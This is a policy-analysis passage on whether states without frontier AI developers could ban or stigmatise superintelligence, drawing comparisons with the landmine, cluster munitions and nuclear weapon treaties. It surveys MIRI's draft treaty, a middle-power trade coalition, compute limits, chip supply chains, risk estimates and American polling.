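France held a meeting in Paris in November that produced the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government of the Netherlands, 2026). Nine governments signed it, including France, Britain and Japan, and so did nine companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic. The companies committed to having ways of shutting down their models, even during training and internal use. The declaration therefore includes commitments from two leading American developers, although the US government did not sign. But its purpose was to make AI safe enough to adopt widely, whereas landmine campaigners never faced governments that wanted civilians to have more mines.

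Barbados and the UN co-hosted a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown on 23 November. allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) reports that António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, called AI "the biggest transfer of power in the history of humankind". He asked member states to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight. His term ends in December 2026, so the work will depend on his successor and the governments that take it up.

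The summit's main text, the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity, urged governments, companies and foundations to invest more in the Global South's capacity to work with AI, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Participants also proposed regional pools of AI chips to give every country a basic level of computing power. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, said every country should be able to build, test and use AI on its own terms. More than 250 people attended, from companies, universities and civil society as well as governments, according to 谭's news report *古特雷斯呼吁建立人工智能风险管理多边框架* (2026). The Call therefore does not commit states as a treaty would.

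Some of the firmest supporters of the landmine convention were poor countries where mines were killing people, whereas many of the complaints in Bridgetown were about having too little AI. A government can want both more access to today's systems and a ban on superintelligence, but it would have to explain to voters and investors how it distinguishes the two.

In late 2025, tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be built safely and kept under control, and the public strongly supported building it. The Global Call for AI Red Lines (2025) asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on limits that no AI developer may cross. Five weeks before that deadline, Guterres was still asking them to begin talks. Anthony Aguirre heads the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI. In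 *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (2026), he welcomed the speeches but wanted every country to halt the most dangerous work, especially recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build more capable AI. He also wanted countries to bar companies that fail basic safety requirements from their markets, which a non-developer could do without anyone else's agreement.

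### The American response

President Trump told the General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI and would encourage the technology rather than restrain it, according to Xinhua's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). The next day his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, warned the Security Council that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

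The Center on International Cooperation notes that the United States did reach a narrow deal with China on AI incidents at about the same time. The United States seems willing to negotiate with the one country that could overtake it, while rejecting rules that the other 190 or so countries might write.

Neither the United States nor China signed the Finnish and Norwegian statement at its launch, although it asked for little. In 1997, supporters of the landmine ban reasoned that a weaker text would not bring in Russia and China, so they might as well have a strong one. Non-developers could make the same argument. But a weak text also keeps supporters who would reject a stronger one. Balakrishnan had ruled out a halt, and President Macron said France intended to take part in the race to build frontier models, so a ban might have lost both governments.

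### Three possible agreements

The table compares three designs that non-developers could consider. The first is a constructed example that applies the nuclear ban's wording to superintelligence. Researchers have published the other two.

| | Plain prohibition | Middle-power agreement | MIRI's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| States it needs at the start | Any group that wants to join | States with 20% of world GDP and 20% of world population | The United States and China |
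| Main duty of members | Not to build, use, host or assist | To restrict trade with outsiders and penalise dangerous development | To limit AI training and put AI chips under inspection |
| Pressure on outsiders | Mainly disapproval | Rising economic penalties, and force in extreme cases | Denial of chips, sanctions, and force as a last resort |
| Checks on compliance | None unless members add them | Relies on a separate verification system | Chip tracking, inspections and whistleblowers |

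### A plain prohibition

Non-developers could promise never to develop, test, possess, receive, use or host superintelligence, or help anyone else do so, as the nuclear ban's parties have promised about nuclear weapons. They would first have to define it. The landmine convention defines mines by how they go off, and the cluster munitions convention defines those weapons by the number and weight of their submunitions. Superintelligence is usually defined by what it can do, which nobody can test until someone has built it, so a company could always say that its next model would fall short of the definition.

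The amount of computing used to train a system is easier to measure. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence, proposes limiting it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would prohibit any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. The limit is low because no one knows how much computing would produce a dangerous system. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about four times as much. A ban with this limit would affect many AI companies that are far from superintelligence, including some in countries that call themselves non-developers.

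Most members would give up nothing by promising not to build superintelligence, since they could not build it anyway. The rules on assistance and hosting could be a heavy burden for some of them, however, because the supply chain for AI chips runs through a few companies outside the United States and China. MIRI identifies the steps that depend on the fewest companies. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest chip circuits. TSMC of Taiwan manufactures almost all AI processors, mostly to designs by Nvidia and other American companies. SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States dominate the market for the high-bandwidth memory that these processors need.

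| Asset | Example | What a strict reading would require |
|---|---|---|
| Chipmaking machines | Netherlands | Stop selling and servicing machines for factories that supply superintelligence projects |
| Chip factories | Taiwan | Refuse orders for those projects |
| Memory plants | South Korea | Refuse to supply memory for their chips |
| Data centres | Any state that rents computing power to foreign developers | Find out what customers are training, and cut off banned work |
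| Investments | Norway, through its state pension fund | Sell shares in the developers, and perhaps in their suppliers |
| Researchers | Any state with strong universities | Bar residents from joining the work at home or abroad |

Governments would probably read the clause less strictly. A cluster bomb has one purpose, whereas the same chip can train a superintelligence, run a hospital's software or forecast the weather. Lawyers usually treat help as unlawful assistance only if the helper knows what the help is for. ASML sells to chipmakers, who supply chip designers, who supply data centres, so the Dutch government could say with some justification that it did not know where the chips ended up.

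Parties to the cluster munitions convention have tended to choose convenient readings where the text allowed it. Australia lets allies store the weapons on its territory, and the Netherlands exempts some index funds from its investment ban. A superintelligence ban meant to restrict chips, machines and memory would therefore need to name them. MIRI's draft is more explicit about people and organisations, since it would make it unlawful to fund, host, supervise, teach or equip banned research anywhere in the world.

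Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips, probably could not become a party to such a ban, because it is not a member of the UN and most treaties negotiated there are not open to it. It could still choose to follow the ban.

The simpler hosting rule would require members to keep foreign companies from training or running superintelligence in data centres on their soil. No such system exists, so members would have nothing to remove when they joined, whereas a NATO state hosting American nuclear bombs would have to remove them if it joined the nuclear ban. Accepting the rule would be much easier now than after data centres had signed contracts and hired staff for the work. Developers could still train their systems elsewhere, and the United States has ample room for data centres.

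The promises not to receive or use superintelligence might be the hardest to keep. If an American company built a system that its owners believed was safe, member states would have to refuse the system's medicines, designs and military advice while their rivals accepted them. Five states left the landmine convention to regain a weapon that costs about €100, and the temptation to leave a superintelligence ban would be far greater.

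The words "never under any circumstances" also fit superintelligence less well than nuclear weapons, because many people who want a prohibition would lift it once the technology was safe. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, looked at treaties including the NPT, the nuclear ban and the Paris Agreement, and found none that set conditions for the whole treaty to lapse. He recommends a fixed period during which a new organisation works out when development can safely resume, and a right to withdraw in extraordinary circumstances.

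Finke suggests four months' notice for withdrawal, which is about the shortest time in which anyone has built a frontier data centre. The nuclear ban treaty requires twelve months. He has in mind an agreement among NATO states and China, whose members would need time to respond if an outsider caught up with them. In a ban among non-developers, the outsiders would be ahead from the start, so a short notice period would mostly make it easier to leave.

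Non-developers would also struggle to get out of the treaty by invoking the rule on fundamental changes of circumstance, which Ukraine has tried to use against the landmine convention. Finke thinks members of an AI treaty might invoke it if a non-party came close to building more advanced AI than they had. But non-developers could hardly claim that they had not foreseen the United States being ahead of them.

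Small states without chip factories, large data centres or big technology investments would find a plain prohibition easiest to join, but their membership would restrict the developers least. The most important test is the Netherlands, which cast the only vote against the nuclear ban. In 2026 it signed the Finnish and Norwegian statement and the Paris declaration, neither of which limits what ASML can sell to the companies that supply American AI developers.

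### The middle-power agreement

A group of researchers published the second design in November 2025. They think middle powers can neither win a race to superintelligence nor persuade the superpowers to stop, so most will end up making a "vassal's wager". Each would ally with a superpower and hope that its ally still respected its sovereignty after gaining a decisive advantage over everyone else. The alliance would not protect a middle power if the superpower lost control of its own system. The researchers conclude that middle powers should act together to prevent anyone from developing superintelligence.

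The agreement is meant to push other states into an inspection system such as the one MIRI has drafted. Members would restrict exports of AI hardware and software to outsiders and imports of AI services from them. They would agree in advance which kinds of AI research would trigger penalties and what those penalties would be. The penalties would start with tighter export controls and rise through targeted sanctions and broad embargoes to complete economic isolation.

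The agreement's supporters expect it to spread through self-interest as well as approval. As more countries joined, outsiders would lose more of their markets and suppliers. Eventually one superpower might join to isolate the other, even if nobody in Washington or Beijing felt ashamed of building superintelligence.

The agreement would take effect once its members had at least 20 per cent of the world's GDP and 20 per cent of its population. The weapons bans needed 30 to 50 ratifications, whatever the size of the states, so this threshold is a much better guarantee that members have some economic weight, but it is also harder to reach. On recent figures, the 20 countries whose leaders signed the Finnish and Norwegian statement have roughly 15 per cent of world GDP but only about 6 per cent of the population. Adding the rest of the European Union would bring them to about a quarter of GDP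 but still less than a tenth of the population. India alone could make up the population shortfall, but it has stayed out of all three weapons bans. Without India, the coalition would need several other populous countries, for example Indonesia, Pakistan, Nigeria and Brazil together.

GDP and population are also poor measures of power over AI. The agreement could take effect without the Netherlands, South Korea or Taiwan, and its members would then have few AI exports to withhold. The drafters could instead require those three to join first, but that would give each of them a veto. The 1996 treaty banning nuclear tests needs 44 named states to ratify it and has still not entered into force.

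Import restrictions would hurt the members too. When the agreement began, the best AI services would all come from companies outside it, mostly American. Members would have to give up some of these services or pay more for them, and rely on weaker ones from companies such as France's Mistral and Canada's Cohere. Many of the governments in Bridgetown were asking for more access to AI, so they would find this hard to accept.

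Under the agreement's most contested provision, members would recognise the most dangerous AI research as an imminent threat equivalent to an armed attack, which would let them claim a right to use force in self-defence. The UN Charter permits self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Some governments extend this to an attack that is about to happen, but few would extend it to research. When Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 and called it self-defence, the Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the attack. The members also could not change the law for non-members. In practice, a threat by middle powers to bomb data centres in the United States or China, both of which have nuclear weapons, would not be believable.

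### How the United States could answer a coalition

The United States could undermine such a coalition by pressuring its members one by one. It could raise tariffs on one country, deny another the newest chips and remind a third that it depends on American troops. Estonia, Latvia and Finland, which signed the 2026 statement on frontier AI, all border Russia. They would have strong reasons not to provoke the United States, because they would need its help in a war.

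Under the proposed agreement, members would have no burdensome obligations until the coalition had passed the 20 per cent thresholds, so governments could commit themselves before they had to antagonise anyone. After that, all members would impose each penalty at the same time, for a breach defined in advance. No single government would have to take the lead, and any retaliation should fall on the whole group.

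Acting together makes it harder to accuse one country of starting the dispute, but the United States would still choose whom to punish, probably the member most likely to give in. To spread the damage, the others would have to compensate that member or respond as though the United States had punished all of them. Since 2023, the European Union has had a law that allows it to respond collectively to economic coercion of one member. A wider coalition would need a similar arrangement, which would have to include military protection for the states that fear Russia or China.

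The thresholds also leave members exposed while they decide whether to ratify, before they have a coalition behind them. The United States pressured its NATO allies over the nuclear ban before negotiations had even begun, and all but the Netherlands stayed away from the talks.

The Dutch and South Korean positions in the chip supply chain would give a coalition some power to retaliate, but the suppliers also depend on the United States. ASML develops and makes the light sources for its most advanced machines in San Diego, so an American export ban could stop it from building those machines. Nvidia and other American companies design most of the processors that TSMC makes, and TSMC already has a factory in Arizona. Micron, an American company, makes memory chips. If the suppliers refused to sell, American developers could still train systems for several years on the chips they already had,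 while the shortage grew.

The researchers concede that once a superpower believes superintelligence is within reach, it may accept enormous temporary losses for a chance at total victory, and even complete economic isolation might not stop it. A coalition would therefore have the best chance of success while the technology still seemed far off, but that is also when governments have the least reason to make sacrifices for one.

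### MIRI's draft and its holdouts

MIRI's draft instead starts with the United States and China, which would form an executive council and lead a coalition that other states could join. The coalition would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitor those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep their chips in a monitored facility. The coalition would also restrict research into better training methods, because these would make smaller amounts of computing more dangerous.

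Scher and colleagues put the United States and China first because of how quickly other developers could catch up. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries stopped but did not enforce the halt elsewhere, the next closest developer would probably need a couple of years. Other countries could stay outside the agreement for longer, provided the coalition controlled the chips.

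The draft can tolerate holdouts because most states could not train a frontier model without chips from the coalition. Members would refuse to sell holdouts chips or chipmaking equipment, and would prevent them from renting computing power remotely. Holdouts' existing chips would wear out or become obsolete. Holdouts that joined would get access to the coalition's supervised computing clusters, and poorer ones would get technical help and pay a smaller share of the monitoring costs. If a state kept working towards superintelligence anyway, the coalition could move from sanctions to cyberattacks and then to seizing or disabling its hardware. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes the last step as a right to "narrow, targeted cyber and military operations" where other methods fail.

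These measures might work against a country with few chips of its own, but a coalition of non-developers would have the United States and China as holdouts, and the measures would be much weaker against them. MIRI's reassurance that "partial adoption is not a deal-breaker" therefore applies to a coalition that already includes both countries. China has been trying to copy each step of the supply chain, which MIRI says is slow work, but the United States already designs the chips and has many of the data centres.

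MIRI's plan names Taiwan and the Netherlands as important partners because of what they make, and its executive council could expand to include states with particular influence over AI. Most countries, however, would have little say over the rules. The NPT similarly gives five states a special status, although MIRI would make the two leading developers stop as well. Balakrishnan told the General Assembly that a lasting agreement must give every state a meaningful stake, not only those with the most advanced models. That standard would be hard to meet in a treaty run by Washington and Beijing, but such a treaty would restrain the countries where most frontier development happens.

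MIRI admits that the political will for its agreement does not exist yet. The middle-power agreement is partly an attempt to create that will, since its members would use trade to push the superpowers into an inspection system like MIRI's. Non-developers could also help without a treaty by working on methods to track chips and verify what they are used for. The superpowers would need these methods no matter who persuaded them to negotiate.

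### Starting with one country, or bargaining instead

Another proposal is for Britain to ban superintelligence in its own law first and then gather a coalition. A national ban needs no treaty conference, and Belgium set a precedent by outlawing antipersonnel mines and cluster munitions before the conventions banning them existed. A British ban could also restrict more than a ban in most non-developer states, such as Austria or Barbados, because it could stop work at Google DeepMind's London headquarters.

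Google is an American company, however, and could move the work and many of the researchers to California. Britain would lose jobs and tax revenue and might delay one developer by some months. Britain is also an unlikely leader for a campaign that Washington opposes, since it relies on American missiles to carry its nuclear warheads. It was cautious in 2026, when it signed the Paris declaration on safeguards but was not among the first signatories of the Finnish and Norwegian statement. A domestic ban would still show more commitment than a promise by a country with no AI industry, because Britain would be giving something up.

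Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, gives middle powers different advice. It thinks someone may well build superintelligence, and asks how other countries can keep enough influence to avoid domination. It does not recommend that they develop frontier AI themselves, because it thinks catching up with the United States would be very hard. Instead, it advises them to secure access to American systems and build up industries that powerful AI will need, such as semiconductors, batteries, solar panels and robots. It suggests that those with nuclear weapons keep the ability to retaliate after an attack, as a source of bargaining power. Later, it says, middle powers should try to ensure that any superintelligence refuses to crush them.

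A government could use its chip industry to bargain for access to superintelligence or to help prevent it, but it would be hard to do both. If the Netherlands promised ASML's machines in exchange for a secure supply of American AI, it could not also threaten to withhold them unless development stopped. Bargaining offers a government a direct benefit and does not depend on other countries, whereas a ban works only if many countries join and comply. But access to American AI would be of little use to anyone if its developers lost control of it.

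## Whether a ban among non-developers could stigmatize superintelligence

A treaty signed only by non-developers would not bind anyone trying to build superintelligence. Its members could still restrain developers by making the work disreputable or withholding something developers need. The table compares superintelligence with landmines, cluster munitions and nuclear weapons on seven points that affect how well disapproval works as a restraint.

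| | Landmines | Cluster munitions | Nuclear weapons | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible victims | More than 26,000 a year in the mid-1990s | Civilians hurt in attacks and by duds afterwards | Survivors of two bombings and of nuclear tests | None, though current AI has caused incidents |
| Usefulness to holders | Modest, except to armies that expect a ground invasion | Considerable against troops and vehicles spread over a wide area | Central to their security | Unknown, but developers expect it to be enormous |
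| Substitutes | Antitank mines, artillery, drones | Guided weapons and shells that seek out vehicles | Nothing that deters as well | Less capable AI, for some of the benefits |
| Clarity of definition | Clear: how the mine goes off | Clear, if partly arbitrary: number, weight and features of submunitions | Clear | Poor: what a future system could do |
| Number of holders | More than 50 states have made them | About 90 states have had stocks | Nine states | None; a few companies are trying |
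| Cost of membership | Low for most states, high beside a hostile army | Moderate for armies with stocks | Low for most states, very high for nuclear powers and their allies | Low for most states today, high for chip suppliers, and possibly high for everyone later |
| Time available | No deadline | No deadline | No deadline, though a war could come at any time | Perhaps a few years |

What helped the landmine campaign most was that mines had visible victims and limited military usefulness. Superintelligence has no such victims, and its expected importance is closer to that of nuclear weapons. Even the campaign against nuclear weapons had witnesses from Hiroshima.

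Substitutes would also help a ban on superintelligence less than they helped the ban on cluster munitions. An army that bought guided shells instead came no closer to having cluster munitions. A country that renounces superintelligence can keep using today's AI, but each improved model is both a substitute for superintelligence and a possible step towards it.

Mines went on killing people every year, so even a late ban saved lives, but a superintelligence ban might save nobody if it took effect after someone had built a system they could not control.

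### How much partial compliance achieves

Suppose ten armies each lay the same number of mines, and nine of them stop. The harm from new mines falls by about 90 per cent if each army's mines are equally dangerous and the tenth army does not lay more. Each army that stops spares some people, whatever the others do.

Suppose five AI developers each have an independent 2 per cent chance per year of causing a catastrophe. The chance that at least one does so in a given year is 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 9.6 per cent. If one developer stops, the risk falls to 1 − 0.98⁴, or about 7.8 per cent. If only non-developers sign a ban, the risk stays at about 9.6 per cent unless the treaty changes what the developers do.

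The 2 per cent figure is invented, and it is high. Five developers each carrying that risk every year would create a 64 per cent chance of catastrophe over ten years. Scher and colleagues write that many people put the total chance of AI causing human extinction at around 10 per cent. Five developers would reach about that level over a decade if each carried a risk of 0.2 per cent a year. If one of them stopped, the ten-year total would fall from 9.5 to 7.7 per cent.

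With either figure, the risk falls by nearly a fifth if one developer in five stops. Partial compliance is therefore almost as useful as it is with landmines, as long as the complying states have developers to stop. A ban among non-developers would stop no developers, just as a landmine ban signed only by countries that never had mines would remove no mines.

The result also depends on how the remaining developers react.

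| What happens | Total yearly risk |
|---|---|
| Five developers continue at 2% each | 9.6% |
| One stops and the other four do not change | 7.8% |
| One stops and the other four race to fill the gap, at 2.5% each | 9.6% |
| One stops and the other four feel less hurried, at 1.5% each | 5.9% |
| All five continue but take more care, at 1% each | 4.9% |
| All five share one flaw, so that either all fail or none does | 2.0%, even if one stops |

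A small increase in haste would thus cancel the benefit of one developer leaving. A delay helps while it lasts, but developers who resume with the same methods face the same yearly risk as before. If researchers used a year's pause to cut each developer's risk from 2 to 1.5 per cent, the combined risk afterwards would be about 7.3 per cent a year.

Forlini (2026), in *Meta’s Muse models reach the AI frontier*, describes a harsher possibility, in which a slowdown is only as effective as its "weakest link". This would be true if the first superintelligence were dangerous however carefully its developer built it. Stopping four of five developers would then only postpone the catastrophe.

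Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the risk from AI depends on what developers do, and objects to imagining AI development as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with fixed odds. If he is right, pressure on developers to be careful could reduce the risk a lot without stopping any of them. But if nobody can yet build superintelligence safely, as MIRI argues, more care would make little difference, and disapproval would have to stop the work altogether.

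### The case for stigma

Governments had built their war plans and alliances around nuclear weapons long before anyone negotiated a ban. Superintelligence does not exist yet, so no army relies on it and no official can credit it with having kept the peace. That should make it easier to renounce than nuclear weapons.

One precedent is the ban on laser weapons designed to blind people permanently. CCW members agreed to it by consensus in 1995, before armies relied on such weapons, and the United States, Russia and China all joined later. But armies expected little from blinding lasers, and a government can become attached to a technology before it has it. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that President Trump already opposes slowing AI development because he fears that China would gain an advantage.

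AI companies may be easier to embarrass than armies, because they have to attract researchers and customers, and most also need investors. Their staff have already put some pressure on them. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI research. The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI.

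On 8 September, Jacob Coxon announced that he was resigning from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI, where he had also worked, of "gambling with our lives". More than 100 million people saw his posts overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that four days later, within a nine-hour period, leading figures at Anthropic, SpaceXAI, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all endorsed slower development.

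The companies also took some action. Anthropic promised to give independent evaluators the same kind of access as employees, and OpenAI said it would do the same, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do.

Anthropic later delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the company wanted better security and better alignment, which means getting a model to do reliably what its developers intend. If one of the five developers in the earlier example posed no risk for six weeks and nothing else changed, the total yearly risk would fall from 9.6 to 9.4 per cent. The delay would reduce the risk further if it also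 made the next model safer.

Disapproval can also reach a company through recruitment. Amodei asks people who joined Anthropic because of a particular responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after a few candidates do this. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, finds this plausible but suspects some candidates name a practice mainly to show Anthropic that they would fit in.

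These events show that disapproval can influence developers, but no treaty caused them, and the resulting norm is weaker than a ban. The companies accepted that they should build AI more carefully, but they did not stop building it. US administrations responded similarly to the stigma against mines, giving up persistent mines but keeping self-destructing ones.

Fear of legislation may explain the companies' response as well as shame does. Fifty-one days before the midterm elections, Berkowitz wrote that publicly putting safety first might be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on someone else's terms. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. He said that if they did not, their statements were an attempt to capture the regulators.

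Voluntary limits are also easy to withdraw. Anthropic pledged to halt development of its models if it could not control their risks, but has since removed that pledge, according to The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026).

Worried employees also don't necessarily leave. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI will kill everyone within ten years at more than 10 per cent, according to Common Dreams. The July statement did not commit its signatories to stop work. It said that competitive pressure discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. Researchers who believe this can think the race is terrible and still want the most careful company to stay in it. A ban that left every developer free to continue would not address their argument, because the competitive pressure would remain.

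Meta's example shows that a company may lose little by ignoring disapproval. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, again rejected a coordinated slowdown in October 2026, the same week Meta released two models that he said had reached the frontier. Customers and investors had heard the same warnings as everyone else, yet Forlini reports that Meta's AI assistant had topped Apple's app chart the month before and that Wall Street expected it to become a new source of revenue.

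Campaigners could ask funds to sell shares in listed developers, which include Alphabet, Meta and, since November 2026, Anthropic. But Textron stopped making cluster munitions mainly because of weak demand and politics in Washington, and AI companies have plenty of customers. Meta funds much of its investment with advertising revenue, and Zuckerberg controls most of its shareholder votes. Divestment would probably matter more to a company that still needs a lot of outside money.

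A ban among non-developers could also be useful after a disaster, even if developers ignored it at first, because other governments could join it without waiting for new negotiations. The 1925 ban on using poison gas came after the gas attacks of the First World War. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) quotes a draft treaty that could serve this purpose. The treaty's first article forbids parties to develop superintelligence and requires them to assist, or at least not impede, reasonable measures to prevent its development in non-party states.

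This argument depends on a disaster bad enough to change minds in Washington and Beijing but not so bad that governments can no longer act. People would also have to blame the attempt to build superintelligence, when they could just as easily blame a criminal or one careless company. After AI agents broke into real computer systems in the summer of 2026, most of the leaders who spoke out asked for better testing and oversight.

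### What Americans disapprove of

Most Americans are uneasy about AI. In an AP-NORC poll in October 2026, 64 per cent said it was developing too fast and 8 per cent said too slowly. *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Quinnipiac University poll, found in September that 73 per cent were concerned that future AI could threaten human survival and 74 per cent had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

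Support for a ban depends heavily on the alternative offered. Data for Progress asked more than 1,300 likely voters about a proposal by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence permanently. Common Dreams reports that 68 per cent supported the proposal, including 63 per cent of Republicans. But in June, when the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* offered 1,007 likely voters a choice between mandatory safety standards and a ban on more powerful systems, 66 per cent chose the standards and 21 per cent chose the ban.

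The two results are compatible. A voter may support a ban when the alternative is doing nothing, but prefer strict rules when a pollster offers that option. In the Quinnipiac poll, 30 per cent wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, while 47 per cent wanted them to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* also found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

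These answers suggest that many Americans disapprove of how companies are building AI more than they object to superintelligence itself. They also worry more about people misusing AI than about AI acting on its own, by 52 to 33 per cent in the Quinnipiac poll. However, Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* reports that 30 per cent of Americans think nobody should ever develop superhuman AI.

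Support for a ban could also fall once opponents argued against it. American support for the nuclear ban was up to 19 points lower among people who had read one counter-argument. Support for safety standards looks firmer, because the AI Policy Institute found large majorities for them even when its questions included counter-arguments.

Data centres give this unease a visible target. In a survey of 1,330 American citizens in early 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 49 per cent opposed new data centres in their area and 21 per cent supported them. But people often object to the noise, energy costs or loss of land, and a company can meet those objections by building somewhere else.

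These polls cover only Americans, so they help show whether a foreign ban would find sympathy in the United States, but not whether Dutch or Korean voters would accept the drawbacks of one. American campaigners already have the Sanders proposal to demand. A treaty could add evidence that other countries were also willing to give up superintelligence, but the rival American officials worry about is China, and a treaty without China would not reassure them.

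### The case against stigma, and the replies to it

Campaigners would have to argue from harm that has not happened yet, a difficulty opponents of autonomous weapons already face. Dumbacher (2025), in *The Path of Most Resistance*, writes that leaders feel less urgency about controlling a technology when its harms are intangible and its uses varied. States have cooperated over cyberattacks and the radio spectrum, but Dumbacher finds no international controls on automation despite decades of military use. Afina and Lewis (2023), in *The nuclear governance model won’t work for AI*, wrote that there was "no hard scientific evidence" of a catastrophic risk from AI.

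The incidents of 2026 have weakened this objection. Most Americans also now worry about human survival, although AI has caused no catastrophe. But Anthropic and OpenAI responded to the incidents by pausing some evaluations and adding safeguards, as a manufacturer would with a faulty product. Such incidents are a strong argument for better testing, but people would still need to be persuaded that testing is not enough.

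AI's popularity is another obstacle. More than a billion people use AI, and many would resent a campaign that seemed to threaten tools they rely on. Supporters of a ban can reply that people can want one use of a technology and reject another, as many do with nuclear power and nuclear weapons. But the companies that sell today's assistants are also working on their successors, so customers who want to stop paying for superintelligence research may have to give up a product they like.

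A vague threshold also makes it harder to say who has done wrong. *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026) points out that law cannot easily define when a machine is like a human mind, and warns that a prohibition may push the work underground or offshore. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) imagines a society that expects highly general AI to get consent before doing anything that affects someone. Which systems count is always a matter of judgement, but people accept this because they think the rule does more good than harm.

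That taboo covers how AI acts, which people can observe much more easily than research inside a company. Campaigners could instead focus on what companies say they are trying to do. Miotti (2026), in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, quotes Altman describing OpenAI as "before anything else … a superintelligence research company". A publicly stated aim is easy to condemn, but a company can describe the same work in other words, as Britain did with its "runway denial mine".

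The expected gains may be too large for shame to matter. The American Enterprise Institute has argued that rivals would keep racing, and pointed to the Chinese company Alibaba, whose chief executive announced a roadmap to superintelligence and more than $53 billion in investments. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), which reports this argument, uses game theory to question whether a pause is against a state's interests.

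*Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, a companion page to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, concedes that a reckless government might go ahead if it saw a 95 per cent chance of great wealth and power and a 5 per cent chance of killing everyone. But the page argues that building superintelligence with anything like today's knowledge would be suicide, and that no government that understood this would want to race.

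Both replies depend on self-interest rather than stigma. If leaders were convinced that superintelligence would kill them, they would have enough reason to stop without feeling ashamed. If they still thought the odds were 95 to 5 in their favour, disapproval from states without AI developers would probably not outweigh what they hoped to gain. A ban might still influence what leaders believe, for example by bringing their scientists together to assess the danger, but they would then be responding mainly to the evidence.

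Pressure would also fall mainly on open societies, an objection critics have also made to the nuclear ban. Berkowitz saw no change of attitude in China like the one among American AI companies. Amodei has said that democracies can safely slow down only by the length of their lead, and that American models are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones.

Supporters can answer that American companies lead, so slowing them would slow the frontier until China catches up. That would gain some time, but perhaps not enough. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Lifland (2026) thinks that reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years of slowdown and therefore probably an agreement with China. Lifland wants AI companies to pause as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then wants governments to negotiate. If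 China refused, Lifland would have development resume as slowly as possible without letting China win. Stigma in democracies could help bring about such a pause, but turning it into a lasting limit would require China's agreement.

Finally, stigma may develop too slowly. The nuclear ban entered into force almost eight years after the first humanitarian conference. Coxon said some people working on AI believe it could threaten human life by the end of the decade. Miotti fears that within a few years, building superintelligence could take so few resources that nobody could monitor it.

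The landmine campaign shows that governments can write and sign a treaty in 14 months when they want to. Opinion among AI leaders moved even faster in September 2026. But changing what outsiders do takes much longer than signing a treaty, and American restraint over mines was still incomplete after 25 years. If the forecasts are right, a ban would need to affect developers almost immediately. It is more likely to do so if its members can withhold something important, or if an accident has already frightened everyone.

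### Separating stigma from material leverage

One way to tell stigma from leverage is to ask whether an action would still slow a developer down if its staff, investors and customers felt no disapproval. Refusing to sell the developer chipmaking machines would, so that is leverage. Engineers who decline to work there on principle are a case of stigma, because they would take the job if they didn't disapprove. A law that bars them from taking it is leverage, even if legislators passed it because they disapproved.

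The distinction between stigma and leverage matters most for developers that public opinion cannot easily influence. Americans' distrust of AI executives does not constrain a Chinese company, but a shortage of chips might. Leverage also works on a company like Meta, which has kept its customers while rejecting a slowdown. But leverage depends on a few suppliers and the governments that control them, whereas any state can express disapproval.

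Miotti, who founded the campaign group ControlAI, proposes a treaty whose parties would ban superintelligence at home and could use export controls, sanctions or intelligence cooperation to deter outsiders from building it. But Miotti wants the United States to lead this effort. A coalition of non-developers would instead have to sanction the United States, so American voters and engineers would hear its moral appeal together with a threat to their economy.

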